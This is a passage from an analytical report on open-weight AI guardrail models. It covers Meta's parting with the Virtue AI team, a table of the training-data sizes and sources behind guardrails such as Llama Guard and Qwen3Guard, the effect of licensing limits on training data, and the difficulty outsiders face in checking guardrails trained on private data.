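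On October 2 Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI hires go, and a spokesman blamed clashing work styles, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. The June hires therefore can't be counted as a lasting increase in Meta's investment. The spokesman said Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, but outsiders can't check whether the lab replaced the team without staff numbers. The lasting effect on robustness research depends more on where the team goes next, and whether it can publish there, than on its short time at Meta.

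Free guardrails don't seem to have pushed Virtue AI into a deal with Meta. *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"), an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports that other companies were also interested in buying the start-up.

### Who can use the results

Free weights give outsiders only part of what the developer knows. *TRACE* lists how much data went into each guardrail and where it came from.

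| Guardrail model | Year | Training examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | 2023 | 13,997 | Anthropic's public data and Meta's own |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 10,500 | Anthropic's public data and Google's own |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | not listed | Meta's own |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 2025 | 514,617 | NVIDIA's named dataset |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 1.19 million | Alibaba's own |
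| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | not listed | OpenAI's own |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 2.80 million | an open set of 200,000 and private data |

A university group could have matched the first Llama Guard's data, which Meta called "low in volume" in *Llama Guard* (2023). YuFeng-XGuard used 200 times as many examples, and at most about 7% of them are in its open dataset. Training a leading guardrail from scratch is therefore much harder than it was in 2023. Improving an existing one still takes little data, as Kim showed with 779 conversations and Pham and colleagues with 1,000 safety cases. That will remain possible only while developers keep releasing new weights.

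A start-up that can train only on commercially licensed prompts doesn't seem to lose much. Cruz Filho and colleagues sorted their training prompts by licence and found that about 23% came from datasets that forbid commercial use or place other conditions on sharing. They then trained a small network with and without those prompts. The extra data raised the main score by half a point out of 100 and the false positive rate by 2.7 percentage points. This was a single run on one of their simplest models, so a larger one might benefit more.

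Private training data is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to check a guardrail. Alibaba published Qwen3Guard's weights but not its 1.19 million training examples. Young suspected that the examples include the public test prompts, which a researcher with access to them could check in an afternoon. Outsiders can only write new prompts, as Young did, and measure how far the score falls.
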